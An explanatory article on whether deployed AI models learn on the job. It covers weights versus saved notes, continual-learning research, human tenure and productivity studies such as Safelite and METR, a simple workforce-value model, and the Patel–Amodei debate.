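# On-the-job learning and the value of AI instances as workers

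## What it means for a deployed model to learn, or not to learn, on the job

On-the-job learning is lasting improvement at a particular job that comes from doing that job. Human workers learn a great deal this way, but AI models learn almost nothing by themselves after release. Any improvement depends on software around the model or on further training. People disagree about how much this lowers an AI system's value as a worker.

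Suppose a company has a new employee and an AI agent, a model that carries out many-step jobs using tools such as email and spreadsheets, each match supplier invoices against purchase orders every week for six months. In the first week the employee asks where the credit notes are and makes some mistakes. By the second month she knows that one supplier always bills freight separately and that the finance director wants exceptions on their own sheet. By the sixth month she no longer needs anything explained. The agent may well do better than her in the first week. But if nobody has added anything around the model, it starts its twenty-sixth week where it started its first. It has to work out the freight line again, and a correction made in March has no effect in April. It may even get worse at the job as the job changes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that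 users' goals change and software interfaces update over weeks or months of deployment. *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer news article on this research, describes the ability to learn incrementally as a large part of what makes human workers valuable.

### Why the agent starts over

A developer makes a language model by training it, which adjusts the model's weights, the (usually many billions of) numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Deployment begins when the developer lets people use the finished model. A user then opens a session, which is one continuous stretch of conversation or work. Everything the model can take into account during that session, including the instructions, the invoices, and its own earlier steps, has to fit into its context window. When the session ends, the window's contents are gone unless something has saved them.

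An instance, or copy, of the model is one running session or agent. A provider can run very many instances at once on identical weights. Each instance runs within a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, saves notes and selects which notes enter the context.

Providers could in principle keep training a model while it works, but mostly they don't. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Another reason is that all customers usually share one set of weights, so training on one firm's invoices would change the model's behaviour for everyone else. Providers also test a model before they release it, and those tests wouldn't cover later changes to the weights. Finally, training on something new can damage abilities the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

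### Weights, saved state and experience

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark that tests whether agents improve over linked work assignments, use a compact formulation that covers every way an agent might learn. Slightly simplified, it is:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes, records and skill files (written procedures for the agent to reuse). The experience e is the record of what the agent did, what happened, and any feedback. U is the procedure that uses e to change the learner. It might be a training run on a cluster of chips, or a few lines of code that append a sentence to a file.

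Zhao and colleagues write the agent's policy as π(a | s), the probability that it takes action a given state s, for a fixed model and harness. The harness builds the model's context from s, so a change in s can alter behaviour even though the weights θ stay the same. For example, adding the sentence "this supplier bills freight separately" to s raises the probability of the right action on the next invoice.

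They also separate s from the state of the workplace. A corrected entry in the accounting system is part of the workplace, while a summary of why the entry was wrong, which the harness can give back to the model, is part of s. The distinction matters when judging an agent by its surroundings, because six months of tidy ledgers show that the agent did the work but not whether it got better at it.

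Three common set-ups differ in which part of the pair changes.

| Set-up | Weights (θ) | Saved state (s) | What the next session starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat session | No change | No lasting change | The same model and an empty context |
| Agent with notes | No change | Changes whenever the harness saves or edits a note | The same model, plus the notes |
| Model fine-tuned on the job's records | Change at each training run | May stay as it was | A somewhat different model |

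The plain chat session is less static than its row suggests. The context fills up and the model's later answers depend on what came earlier, so strictly speaking, s changes during the session and resets when it ends.

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), ranks the places where a system can store experience by how much effort an update takes and how reliably the system can use the result. Weights take the most effort to change and give the most stable recall. Notes outside the model are easy to write and easy for a person to inspect, but they help only if the system retrieves the right one at the right time. The context window is the quickest to use and the most volatile.

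### What counts as continual learning

Continual learning is the research term for improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. As people commonly use it for deployed agents, it sets three conditions:

1. The agent undergoes lasting updates during deployment, to θ, to s or to both.
2. Through those updates it gains useful knowledge or ability efficiently, without needing thousands of repetitions to pick up what a person picks up from two or three.
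3. It does not catastrophically forget what it could do before.

Condition 1 is close to yes-or-no, but the other two come in degrees, so it makes more sense to ask how good a continual learner an agent is than whether it is one.

Condition 3 applies to notes as well as to weight changes. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) studies an agent with frozen weights and one evolving file of written skills. Every task shares that file, so an edit that helps with one kind of work but hurts another keeps doing harm, and the losses build up into what the paper calls procedural forgetting. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives an example from program repair, in which a rule the agent learned from boundary-condition bugs can later appear in prompts for sorting tasks, where it doesn't belong.

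*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's standing instructions to improve them, without changing its weights. On a set of financial questions, GEPA raised the performance of a small open model by almost 40%. When GEPA then kept rewriting the same instructions for biology questions, accuracy on the financial questions fell nearly back to its starting level.

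The same paper objects to defining continual learning mainly by the absence of forgetting, and proposes "increasing competence as the world changes" instead. This definition is more useful for thinking about jobs. If the company raises the limit above which an invoice needs a second signature, an agent that still applies the old limit has forgotten nothing but is now wrong. A good learner has to update that belief without changing related ones. Condition 3 should therefore protect abilities that are still useful, which is also how Zhao and colleagues word it.

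In-context learning within one session falls outside the definition because it fails condition 1, which requires learning to persist, whether or not weights change. An agent told on Monday morning to put the exceptions on a separate sheet will do so all day, but the instruction will be gone when a new session opens on Tuesday. In-place TTT, one of the methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, changes weights while the model reads an input but resets them before the next one, so its updates last no longer than a context window would. Hou and colleagues draw the same line, noting that letting a model search or sample longer can improve a single answer but usually leaves the system unchanged.

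Looking up a stored fact is also different. When the agent finds a supplier's address in a database, it uses information somebody else put there, and its own work has added nothing to s.

When the provider releases a better model, it swaps θ for new weights. The agent may reconcile invoices noticeably better the next day, but it still has no information about the freight line. The company has in effect replaced its new starter with a more talented new starter. That can be worth a lot, perhaps more than six months of experience in some jobs, but the improvement did not come from doing this job.

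### Three hard cases

**A perfect diary.** Imagine an agent that records every invoice, email and correction, and can recall what happened on any date. In month six, it still makes the same mistakes at the same rate as in month one. The diary is a lasting update and the agent has forgotten nothing, so conditions 1 and 3 hold. Condition 2 fails, at least if "useful" means useful for the work. Memory tests can miss this failure. Zhao and colleagues note that benchmarks that test an agent's recall of past conversations do not measure whether what it kept helps with the next task.

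A model with frozen weights can still gain skill from stored records of its work. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory learned from verdicts on its work and from corrections after the fact. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only search a fixed store of documents. Records can help even when they haven't been distilled into general lessons. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) tested a frozen model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and compared stored episodes with skills distilled from them. Using both gave 63.2% success. Episodes alone scored 3.3 percentage points lower, and distilled skills alone, which took up less of the context than episodes, scored 12.7 points lower.

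An agent's diary is useful if it improves later performance, which has to be measured. The usual way is to compare the agent with a stateless baseline, the same system with no access to its earlier experience. If the two do equally well in month six, the diary has stored the agent's experience without improving its work.

**A context window as long as a career.** Suppose an agent's session never ends and everything it has read or done stays in its context, so its in-context learning never expires. If the agent actually improves, this counts as continual learning on the definition above. That seems right, because the learning only has to persist for as long as the job lasts. Anyone who holds that real learning must change the weights would have to explain what a worker who improves steadily for thirty years is missing.

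Hou and colleagues describe two practical limits on learning through the context window. The hard limit is length, since even a window of a million tokens (word fragments) or more is finite. For example, if an agent read and wrote 200,000 tokens per working day, it would fill a million-token window in a week and produce about 25 million tokens in six months. The soft limit is attention, because models use material unevenly depending on where it sits in the window, so doubling the length does not double the usable information.

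*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a more optimistic essay, predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will add up to something quite useful without any new kind of learning. It also reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, treats notes at the start of its context as important even when they are irrelevant to the question. This looks like a small example of the soft ceiling, although according to the essay, newer models do better.

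A provider could collect successful work sessions from all its customers, train on them, and ship an updated model every month. This would change the weights permanently, but *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* does not count it as continual learning.

Whether monthly updates based on deployment experience count as learning on the job depends on who the learner is. If it is the provider's whole operation, with the model as its product, they arguably count, because the operation uses that experience to improve the model. If it is the agent processing invoices at one company, they mostly don't. That agent learns nothing between releases, and each update reflects what was common across thousands of workplaces, so it is unlikely to include the habits of one supplier. The provider may also have good reason to leave such details out, since one customer's private business should not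 surface in another customer's session. The agent therefore gets better at handling invoices in general, but gains little of the workplace-specific knowledge that makes a human employee quick by month six.

Retraining a model on a single customer's data could meet all three conditions. Inc. Russia describes a start-up, Trajectory, whose service connects an openly available model to a client's work applications, collects data on how well the model does there, and retrains it automatically. This meets the conditions if the service works as the company claims and the model keeps its old abilities. Trajectory's developers compare ordinary base models to very bright graduate students in their first job, in an economy that places more value on thirty years' experience.

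Counting each AI instance as one worker leaves out differences in experience. The same count could describe a staff of veterans or of first-week hires, depending on what θ and s contain about the job when each instance starts.

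## How much of a worker's output comes from experience in the job

The difference in output between veterans and first-week hires varies by job, and researchers have measured it in only a few jobs. Car-glass installers, for example, fit about 50% more windshields after a year than in their first month. An AI instance that starts every session afresh would miss the part of such a gain that comes from things the model doesn't already know.

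The economist Gary Becker divided workers' knowledge and skills into general human capital, which raises a person's output at any employer, and firm-specific human capital, which raises it only at the firm where the person acquired it. Occupational skill falls between the two, since a worker can take it to another employer in the same trade. For someone matching supplier invoices, arithmetic is general, knowing what a credit note does is occupational, and knowing which supplier bills freight separately is firm-specific. Training on public text gives a language model a lot of general and occupational skill, often more than a new clerk has, but it can't teach the model which supplier bills freight separately, because nobody published that information.

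Human learning curves therefore overstate how much inexperience limits an AI instance's output when they mainly reflect workers learning the trade, and are a fairer guide when they reflect workers learning how a particular firm operates. Most available measurements combine both kinds of learning.

### A year of fitting windshields

*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) uses unusually clean data from Safelite, then the largest installer of car glass in the United States. Safelite's installers traveled to customers and mostly worked alone, and the company's computers recorded how many windshields each of them fitted. Shaw and Lazear followed 1,225 installers from the day they started, for up to 19 months in 1994 and 1995. Their regression gives every installer a separate baseline, so the learning curve comes from comparing each installer's output with their own earlier output.

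Installers' output was 53% higher after a year than at the start, though the published version of the paper, *Tenure and output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008), reports the same gain at eight months. A new installer therefore produces about 65% of what she will produce after that gain.

Some of the first-year gain in output may come from effort rather than learning. Safelite was moving its staff from hourly pay to piece rates at the time, and the first-year gain was 62% under hourly pay but 37% under piece rates. Installers who switched to piece rates produced 18% more on average, although they already knew how to do the job. Shaw and Lazear accept that rising effort could explain part of the larger gain under hourly pay, so 37% is the safer estimate of learning alone.

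Their method also corrects for the tendency of weak workers to leave. Under hourly pay, installers who left within six months had started out producing 37% less than those who stayed. When Shaw and Lazear left out the individual baselines, the early part of the curve became over 50% steeper. Part of the gap between veterans and new starters therefore comes from weak workers leaving, and an AI instance doesn't miss out on that part by failing to learn.

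It is unclear how far the result applies to office work. Shaw and Lazear expect more complex jobs to have longer and less steep learning curves, and they think their data understate the returns to skill across occupations. Because all the data come from one company, Safelite, they also can't separate what installers learned about windshields from what they learned about the company. In principle the skill belongs to the occupation, and installers do move between glass companies. So this precise learning curve may contain little company-specific knowledge, which matters most for a trained model.

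Economists who lack output data have usually looked at pay instead. If wages rise with years at one firm by more than general work experience explains, the extra should reflect firm-specific skill. Shaw and Lazear note that these estimates differ markedly with the method and the data, and their own results give a reason to think that wage growth can overstate or understate learning. Hourly pay at Safelite stayed flat for an installer's first 19 months, so an economist with only payroll data would have concluded that installers learned nothing in that time. Becker's theory can account for some of this, because a firm needn't pay the full value of a skill that is worth nothing to other firms.

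Over longer careers, the pattern reversed. Hourly workers' output peaked in the second year and then fell from 2.2 windshields a day to 1.6, while their pay kept rising. The 2008 version describes the evidence for this reversal as less reliable. But firms use rising pay to keep people working hard, as well as to reward what they have learned. The wage return to tenure, whether small or large, is therefore weak evidence of how much local knowledge is worth.

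### Experience passed on as text

For office work, the study closest to the Safelite one is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The company introduced in stages an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not. The assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

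The agents improved with experience even without the assistant. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that agents who never had it were resolving about 2.6 problems an hour at ten months, though their improvement was uneven. Agents improved faster with the assistant, and those who had it did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six. With the assistant, agents overall resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the less skilled and less experienced resolved 30% more. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

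We would expect this pattern if the assistant mostly gave new agents knowledge that the good ones already had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found some evidence for this in the chats, where low-skill agents began to write more like high-skill ones. When software failures stopped the suggestions, agents still did better than they had before the tool arrived, especially those who had followed its advice most closely.

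Suggested replies can pass on at least four months' worth of a support agent's experience. This matters for AI instances because a harness can, in principle, put whatever people can pass on as text into a context window. It also weakens the idea that most of what a worker learns in six months can't be written down.

But the assistant sometimes made no suggestion on topics with too little training data, and the gains were largest on moderately rare problems, where agents had little practice but the system still had enough examples. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer experiment at Alibaba, in which support agents randomly assigned an AI assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received better ratings from customers, but were no better at resolving the underlying problems. Refunds and late deliveries may depend on things a suggested reply can't change.

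Someone also has to gain the experience first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If the best agents write fewer of their own replies, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from when new problems come up.

### Contractors and maintainers on the same code

Software provides a more direct comparison of people with and without local knowledge. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task in human working time that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It gets the human times from skilled professionals who have about five years' relevant experience on average but haven't seen the task before. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues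 (2025) checked how much this unfamiliarity matters. They timed outside contractors and the maintainers, who look after the code, on issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from one of METR's own code repositories.

They obtained both times for only four issues. Maintainers scored the solutions from 0 to 1, where 1 means ready to merge without changes.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's mark | Ratio | Extra minutes |
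|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 |
| Reweighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 | 93 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 1 | 14 | 64 |
| Comments across ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times longer. That ratio shouldn't carry much weight, because it comes from four issues, three of them tiny. The last column suggests that a newcomer spends roughly an hour to an hour and a half finding her way around, then works at something closer to a maintainer's pace. On a five-minute fix, nearly all her time would go to orientation. On an issue that took a maintainer 235 minutes, 80 minutes of orientation would leave her at about 75% of the maintainer's speed, though this is only a projection,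 since nobody timed a contractor on that issue. An employee goes through most of this orientation once, whereas an instance with no saved state repeats it every session.

The models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, are long out of date, but how they failed is still informative. None fully completed the ten-file commenting job in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed only five minutes. Across the issues, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. But the models and the contractors struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what the data management program DVC was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. In Becker's terms, the contractors lacked some occupational skill as well as local knowledge, while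 the models mainly lacked local knowledge.

For an employer, a two-hour time horizon measured in contractor time might therefore cover only the jobs that a maintainer finishes in 7 to 24 minutes, if the ratios held generally. That horizon, like later ones measured the same way, is based on how long a task takes a capable person on her first day with the code.

METR's trial with experienced developers provides less direct evidence for the same conclusion. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed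 it had reduced it by 20%.

Before each coin flip in the later part of the trial, developers also rated how familiar the task was. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. One developer said that the AI often behaved like a new contributor to the repository and made edits in the wrong place. Another described a line of code that had to stay for backward compatibility in an odd case, but the model had no access to that information. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. They also list unreliable output and very large codebases among the likely causes, so the 19% slowdown can't be attributed to missing local knowledge alone.

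The gap may already have narrowed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In results published in February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

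METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The estimates are weak evidence, but they suggest that the returning developers gained more than the others. If local knowledge were a fixed barrier, one would expect them to have gained the least, given their long history on mature projects. Any improvement since the first trial presumably came from better models and tools, because no assistant had spent years on these projects. Some of a newcomer's handicap seems to shrink as the newcomer gets better at finding things out.

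Self-reports give much larger numbers. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. One question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. METR doubts that the effects are this large, which is reasonable because developers' estimates in the first trial were so wrong. The answers also describe a person working with AI, and the person has local knowledge that the AI lacks.

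### The permanent newcomer

A simple model shows how much all this could matter. Suppose that an employee's output, as a fraction of a fully experienced colleague's, follows

q(t) = 1 − 0.6·e^(−t/4)

where t is months in the job. She starts at 0.4, reaches 0.78 after four months and 0.97 after a year. Her average over two years is the area under the curve divided by 24:

average = 1 − 0.6 × (4/24) × (1 − e^(−6)) ≈ 0.90

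An instance that starts at the same level and stays there produces 0.4 every month, so it is worth 0.4/0.90, or about 0.444, of such an employee. If the work divides into parts that instances can do separately, 1,000 instances do the work of about 444 employees. The 0.6 and the 4 are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for office work.

More generally, let s be the starting level and τ the learning time, which is the number of months it takes the remaining gap to shrink by about 63%. The average over two years is then 1 − (1 − s)·(τ/24)·(1 − e^(−24/τ)), and each instance is worth s divided by that average. The table shows how many employees 1,000 instances would match.

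| Starting level s | τ = 1 month | τ = 4 months | τ = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 104 | 118 | 164 |
| 0.4 | 410 | 444 | 540 |
| 0.65 | 660 | 690 | 766 |
| 0.9 | 904 | 915 | 941 |

The size of the discount depends mostly on the starting level. If a new hire starts at 0.9, almost fully useful on the first day, the discount nearly vanishes. At 0.1, roughly what the contractors' ratios imply if taken literally, it removes more than four-fifths of the workforce. Safelite's installers started at about 0.65.

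Learning time matters less, and the instances compare better when a job takes longer to learn, because over two years the human also spends more of her time as a newcomer. The result therefore depends on how long people stay. With s at 0.4 and τ at 12 months, 1,000 instances match 540 employees who stay for two years, but only 426 who stay for ten. Against temps who leave after a month, on the original four-month curve, they match 853, so an employer who already relies on short-term staff loses little by using workers that never learn.

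Little is known about how long people take to become productive in a new job. Kwa and colleagues suggest that new hires begin to create value after about one month, but cite onboarding times from a few weeks to more than a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that employees take about six months to become net productive. Measuring net productivity makes a big difference because it subtracts the time that colleagues spend explaining and checking. If a newcomer uses up more of other people's time than her work is worth, s is zero or negative, and a thousand permanent newcomers are worth nothing or less. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to mark a solution, and they could have fixed some of those issues themselves in five minutes.

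The largest assumption in the other direction is that an instance starts out as productive as a human newcomer. A model that has more occupational skill or works faster may start well ahead. In the original example, an instance that produced 2.25 times as much as a new hire would match the average employee without learning anything. If its learning curve had the same shape, experience could still eventually multiply its output by almost 2.5 (from 0.4 of its full level towards 1).

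The model also assumes that nothing carries over between sessions. If written notes let each instance start at the level of an employee at month four, the 444 would become 866. The support-agent study suggests that this is possible in some jobs. The curve also overstates human output in one respect, because it never declines. At Safelite, output on piece rates fell from 2.9 windshields a day to 2 over the long run, which Shaw and Lazear attribute more to boredom than to lost skill.

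Finally, the arithmetic treats 0.4 as an amount that can be added up across copies. That is reasonable for separate invoices, where a slower worker clears fewer. It fails for a task like the ten-file commenting job, where the models of the time produced no acceptable result, rather than a fraction of the maintainer's. More copies help with such a task only if one of them eventually succeeds and somebody can tell which one did.

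## The argument that missing on-the-job learning is the main bottleneck

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called continual learning a "huge bottleneck", and much of the later debate has been a reply to it. An AI instance that never learns its job loses little if newcomers to that job are useful straight away, or if notes can hold most of what an experienced worker knows. Patel thinks neither is true of most office jobs. AGI (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed definition, but Patel has since used it to mean AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

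Patel argued partly from his own failures. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language model tools that would tidy his podcast's automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and co-write essays passage by passage. Language models ought to do best at short, text-in, text-out jobs like these, and he rated them five out of ten. He thought that was impressive, but he could find no way to coach them, and he still hired a person to rewrite the transcripts. His human editors, by contrast, had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking hard about what the audience liked.

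His argument has four premises:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Language models don't do this. Whatever a model picks up in a session goes when the session ends.
3. Prompts, saved notes and fine-tuning are poor substitutes.
4. No quick solution is in sight, because there is no obvious way to fit continuous learning into models of the present kind.

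Premises 1 to 3 imply that the models of mid-2025 would not transform office work even if firms adopted them fully. Patel expected less than 25% of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped completely. He was answering Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bricken had said on the podcast that white-collar automation would arrive within five years even if progress stalled, because data on these tasks is easy enough to collect.

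Only Patel's forecast needs premise 4. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his channel and tastes as well as a human editor would. He expects models to jump in value once they can learn this way, partly because copies could pool what they learn, so he is pessimistic only about the years before then.

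### What employees are valuable for

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay in a comment at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), but thought that Patel used "intelligence" in an unusual way, since people often count fast learning as part of it. The first premise then compares the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem in an hour with the ability to get better at a job over months. Greenblatt noted that the two go together in people, while models are relatively worse at the second.

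The measured learning curves support a weaker claim than premise 1. When they started, Safelite's installers could already produce most of what they would produce later. METR's outside contractors, who were many times slower than the maintainers, fit Patel's premise better. Video editing is probably closer to the METR case, because one person's taste decides what counts as good work. "Mainly" is therefore true of only some jobs, and nobody has measured enough jobs to say what share.

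Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered coding as a counterexample on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that unfamiliarity with the codebase is not high on the list of complaints he sees about Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the codebase serves as an external memory that few other jobs have. Amodei thought this supported his argument, because if a model can get from reading the codebase what a new engineer needs six months to learn, then it has done that learning inside its context window.

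Amodei's reply covers only written knowledge, so it leaves out cases like the backward-compatibility problem in METR's first trial. Customer complaints are also a skewed sample, since firms whose work depends on unwritten knowledge may never have become heavy users. Patel's evidence had a weakness too, because he relied on the slowdown in that same trial, which did not appear in METR's later, less reliable estimates.

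Amodei described an AI video editor that would learn the job by watching the earlier interviews, going through the history of edits, reading what people said online about past episodes, and asking Patel and his staff questions. He thought the main obstacle was that models weren't yet reliable enough at operating a computer. Such an agent would still start as a newcomer every time, though it could do the background reading in minutes. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of what it needs to know is in the files, and on whether Patel would be willing to answer the same questions each week.

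Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that even if people are valuable because they learn on the job, AI systems needn't be valuable for the same reason. He compares this to engineers improving an airliner, who don't try to make it more like a bird. He would rather have AI that augments human labour than AI that takes over a human's position. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly expects firms to rebuild their work around what models can do, instead of giving up as soon as a model doesn't fit a job designed for a person.

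This is a good objection to the claim that AI without on-the-job learning can't transform office work. It is a weaker argument that an instance is worth as much as an employee. If a firm has a person do the work that needs local knowledge and gives the rest to ten AI instances, this may be very productive, but the number of useful instances depends on how many informed people the firm has to direct them.

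### The saxophone lessons

Hardly anyone disputes that premise 2 is true of a model's weights, but it is less certain for whole systems. Patel himself reports that when he co-writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad and he rewrites them. After about four paragraphs its suggestions become good, but that improvement is lost by the next session. Lambert replied that ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information between conversations, had already become far better for him, and that he expected stronger models to make such features seem magical within 18 months.

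The ease of switching between coding agents suggests that they still accumulate little knowledge on the job. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel pointed out that he can start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code without difficulty. Nobody could replace a human engineer halfway through a project so easily. Amodei could fairly reply that the switch is easy because the codebase holds everything that matters, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement about coding.

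The main dispute is over premise 3. Patel asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails too, the teacher improves the instructions and calls in another student. Patel thinks that no amount of revision would make the instructions good enough to teach a beginner to play, and that users can teach a model only through such instructions. He was still using the analogy in August 2026, now with an endless queue of students who leave notes for one another.

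The analogy is persuasive because playing an instrument is a physical skill, and physical skills are the hardest to put into words. Most office work is easier to describe. The student in the analogy is also a complete beginner, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of general and occupational skill. It is more like an experienced player joining an unfamiliar band, who may need only the set list and a page of notes on the singer's preferences. Suggested replies helped new support agents in this way, although those agents could also learn from using them.

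Mowshowitz adds that the teacher in this story has unusual powers. The instructions can run to hundreds of thousands of words, with far more stored in files. The student can build tools, or give parts of the job to other students with different instructions. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as he likes, so he could test one set of notes against another, which no manager can do with an employee.

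Mowshowitz calls Patel's trouble with co-writing a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel is using the tool badly. If four rewritten paragraphs are enough to show the model Patel's style, he could save examples like these and load them at the start of every session. This seems right, since in Patel's own story the model picked up his taste from text, which he can keep. It is less clear that the method extends to a job where a good example is a three-hour video, or where the worker has to deal with a colleague who is difficult in ways that nobody would write down.

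Patel has a better case against automatic summaries. Claude Code compresses a long session into a summary, and he found that it would then often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to reach together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as a careful programmer would, though he didn't yet know whether that worked. A comment would fix this case, but whoever writes a note has to guess which details will matter later, and an employee who remembers the episode depends less on guessing right.

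Mowshowitz points out that companies invest enormous amounts in people, and that in many jobs an employee doesn't pay her way for years. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency that hospitals can't run without subsidy. Patel's hundred hours of tinkering is little time by comparison, but he had to put in those hours himself. A new employee works about 1,000 hours in her first six months and does most of the learning herself, with occasional guidance from her boss. If a model becomes good only after its user has collected examples, built tools and tested notes, the user has done the work of learning that an employee would do herself.

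### Training a skill in beforehand

Fine-tuning is the other substitute in premise 3. Its most important form here is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires an environment, a practice version of the task with a way to grade the result. Patel objects that his editors got good without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their work. He could imagine a model that designed its own exercises from general feedback, but thought this would be really hard to build.

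Greenblatt disagreed about the principle. His best guess was that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably work, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature.

Patel (2025) in effect replies in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a dinner with a biologist who had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel accepts that they could, but argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides,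 then another for the next small task, when a typical day contains a hundred such tasks.

This turns premise 3 into a question about costs. A custom training run is worth doing when

F < n × v

where F is the cost of building and checking it, n is the number of times the task will come up before it changes, and v is the saving each time. With made-up figures of $20,000 for F and $2 for v, the laboratory would need more than 10,000 dots to break even. For the use of a web browser, n runs to billions across all customers, so developers train that skill in once. For a local habit, such as one supplier's separate freight bills, n may be 26 in half a year. A person learns it from one remark, so her F is close to zero.

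On this reading, premise 3 isn't permanent, because F can fall. Automatic retraining services like Trajectory's are attempts to lower it. Firms can also share the cost by specialising a model in stages. For example, a software supplier could tune a model for legal work in general, and a law firm could then adapt that version to its own work. Patel's argument is strongest for the remaining tasks, which are too small and change too often to justify even a cheap training run. He believes people underestimate how much of most jobs consists of such tasks.

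The December essay also draws evidence from developers' spending on environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI isn't near if they won't. One reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but not for skills that differ from company to company.

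The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A developer that expected on-the-job learning in two years would still want a product to sell in the meantime. People also train for years before starting work, as the doctors in Mowshowitz's example do, even though they can learn on the job. The spending does suggest that developers weren't counting on models to pick up such skills by themselves in the next year or so.

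### Work that a model can't rehearse

Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a fair account of the fuller answer optimists had by June 2026. They argue that models learn very inefficiently in training, perhaps a millionth as efficiently as a person by Patel's figure, but that training happens once and its results are used in billions of sessions. In their view, learning within a session is what matters, and models have been getting better at it as developers add more reinforcement learning. If context windows keep growing, an agent might keep its first six months on the job in context and never need a change to its weights.

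Patel's response starts by asking why models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding or mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop. He thinks fast improvement also requires a task to be "grindable", his word for work that a developer can run thousands of times in parallel from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each work on the same copy of a software project, but they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would notice and block them. Developers can build replicas of popular websites and applications, and he expects this to fix computer use before long.

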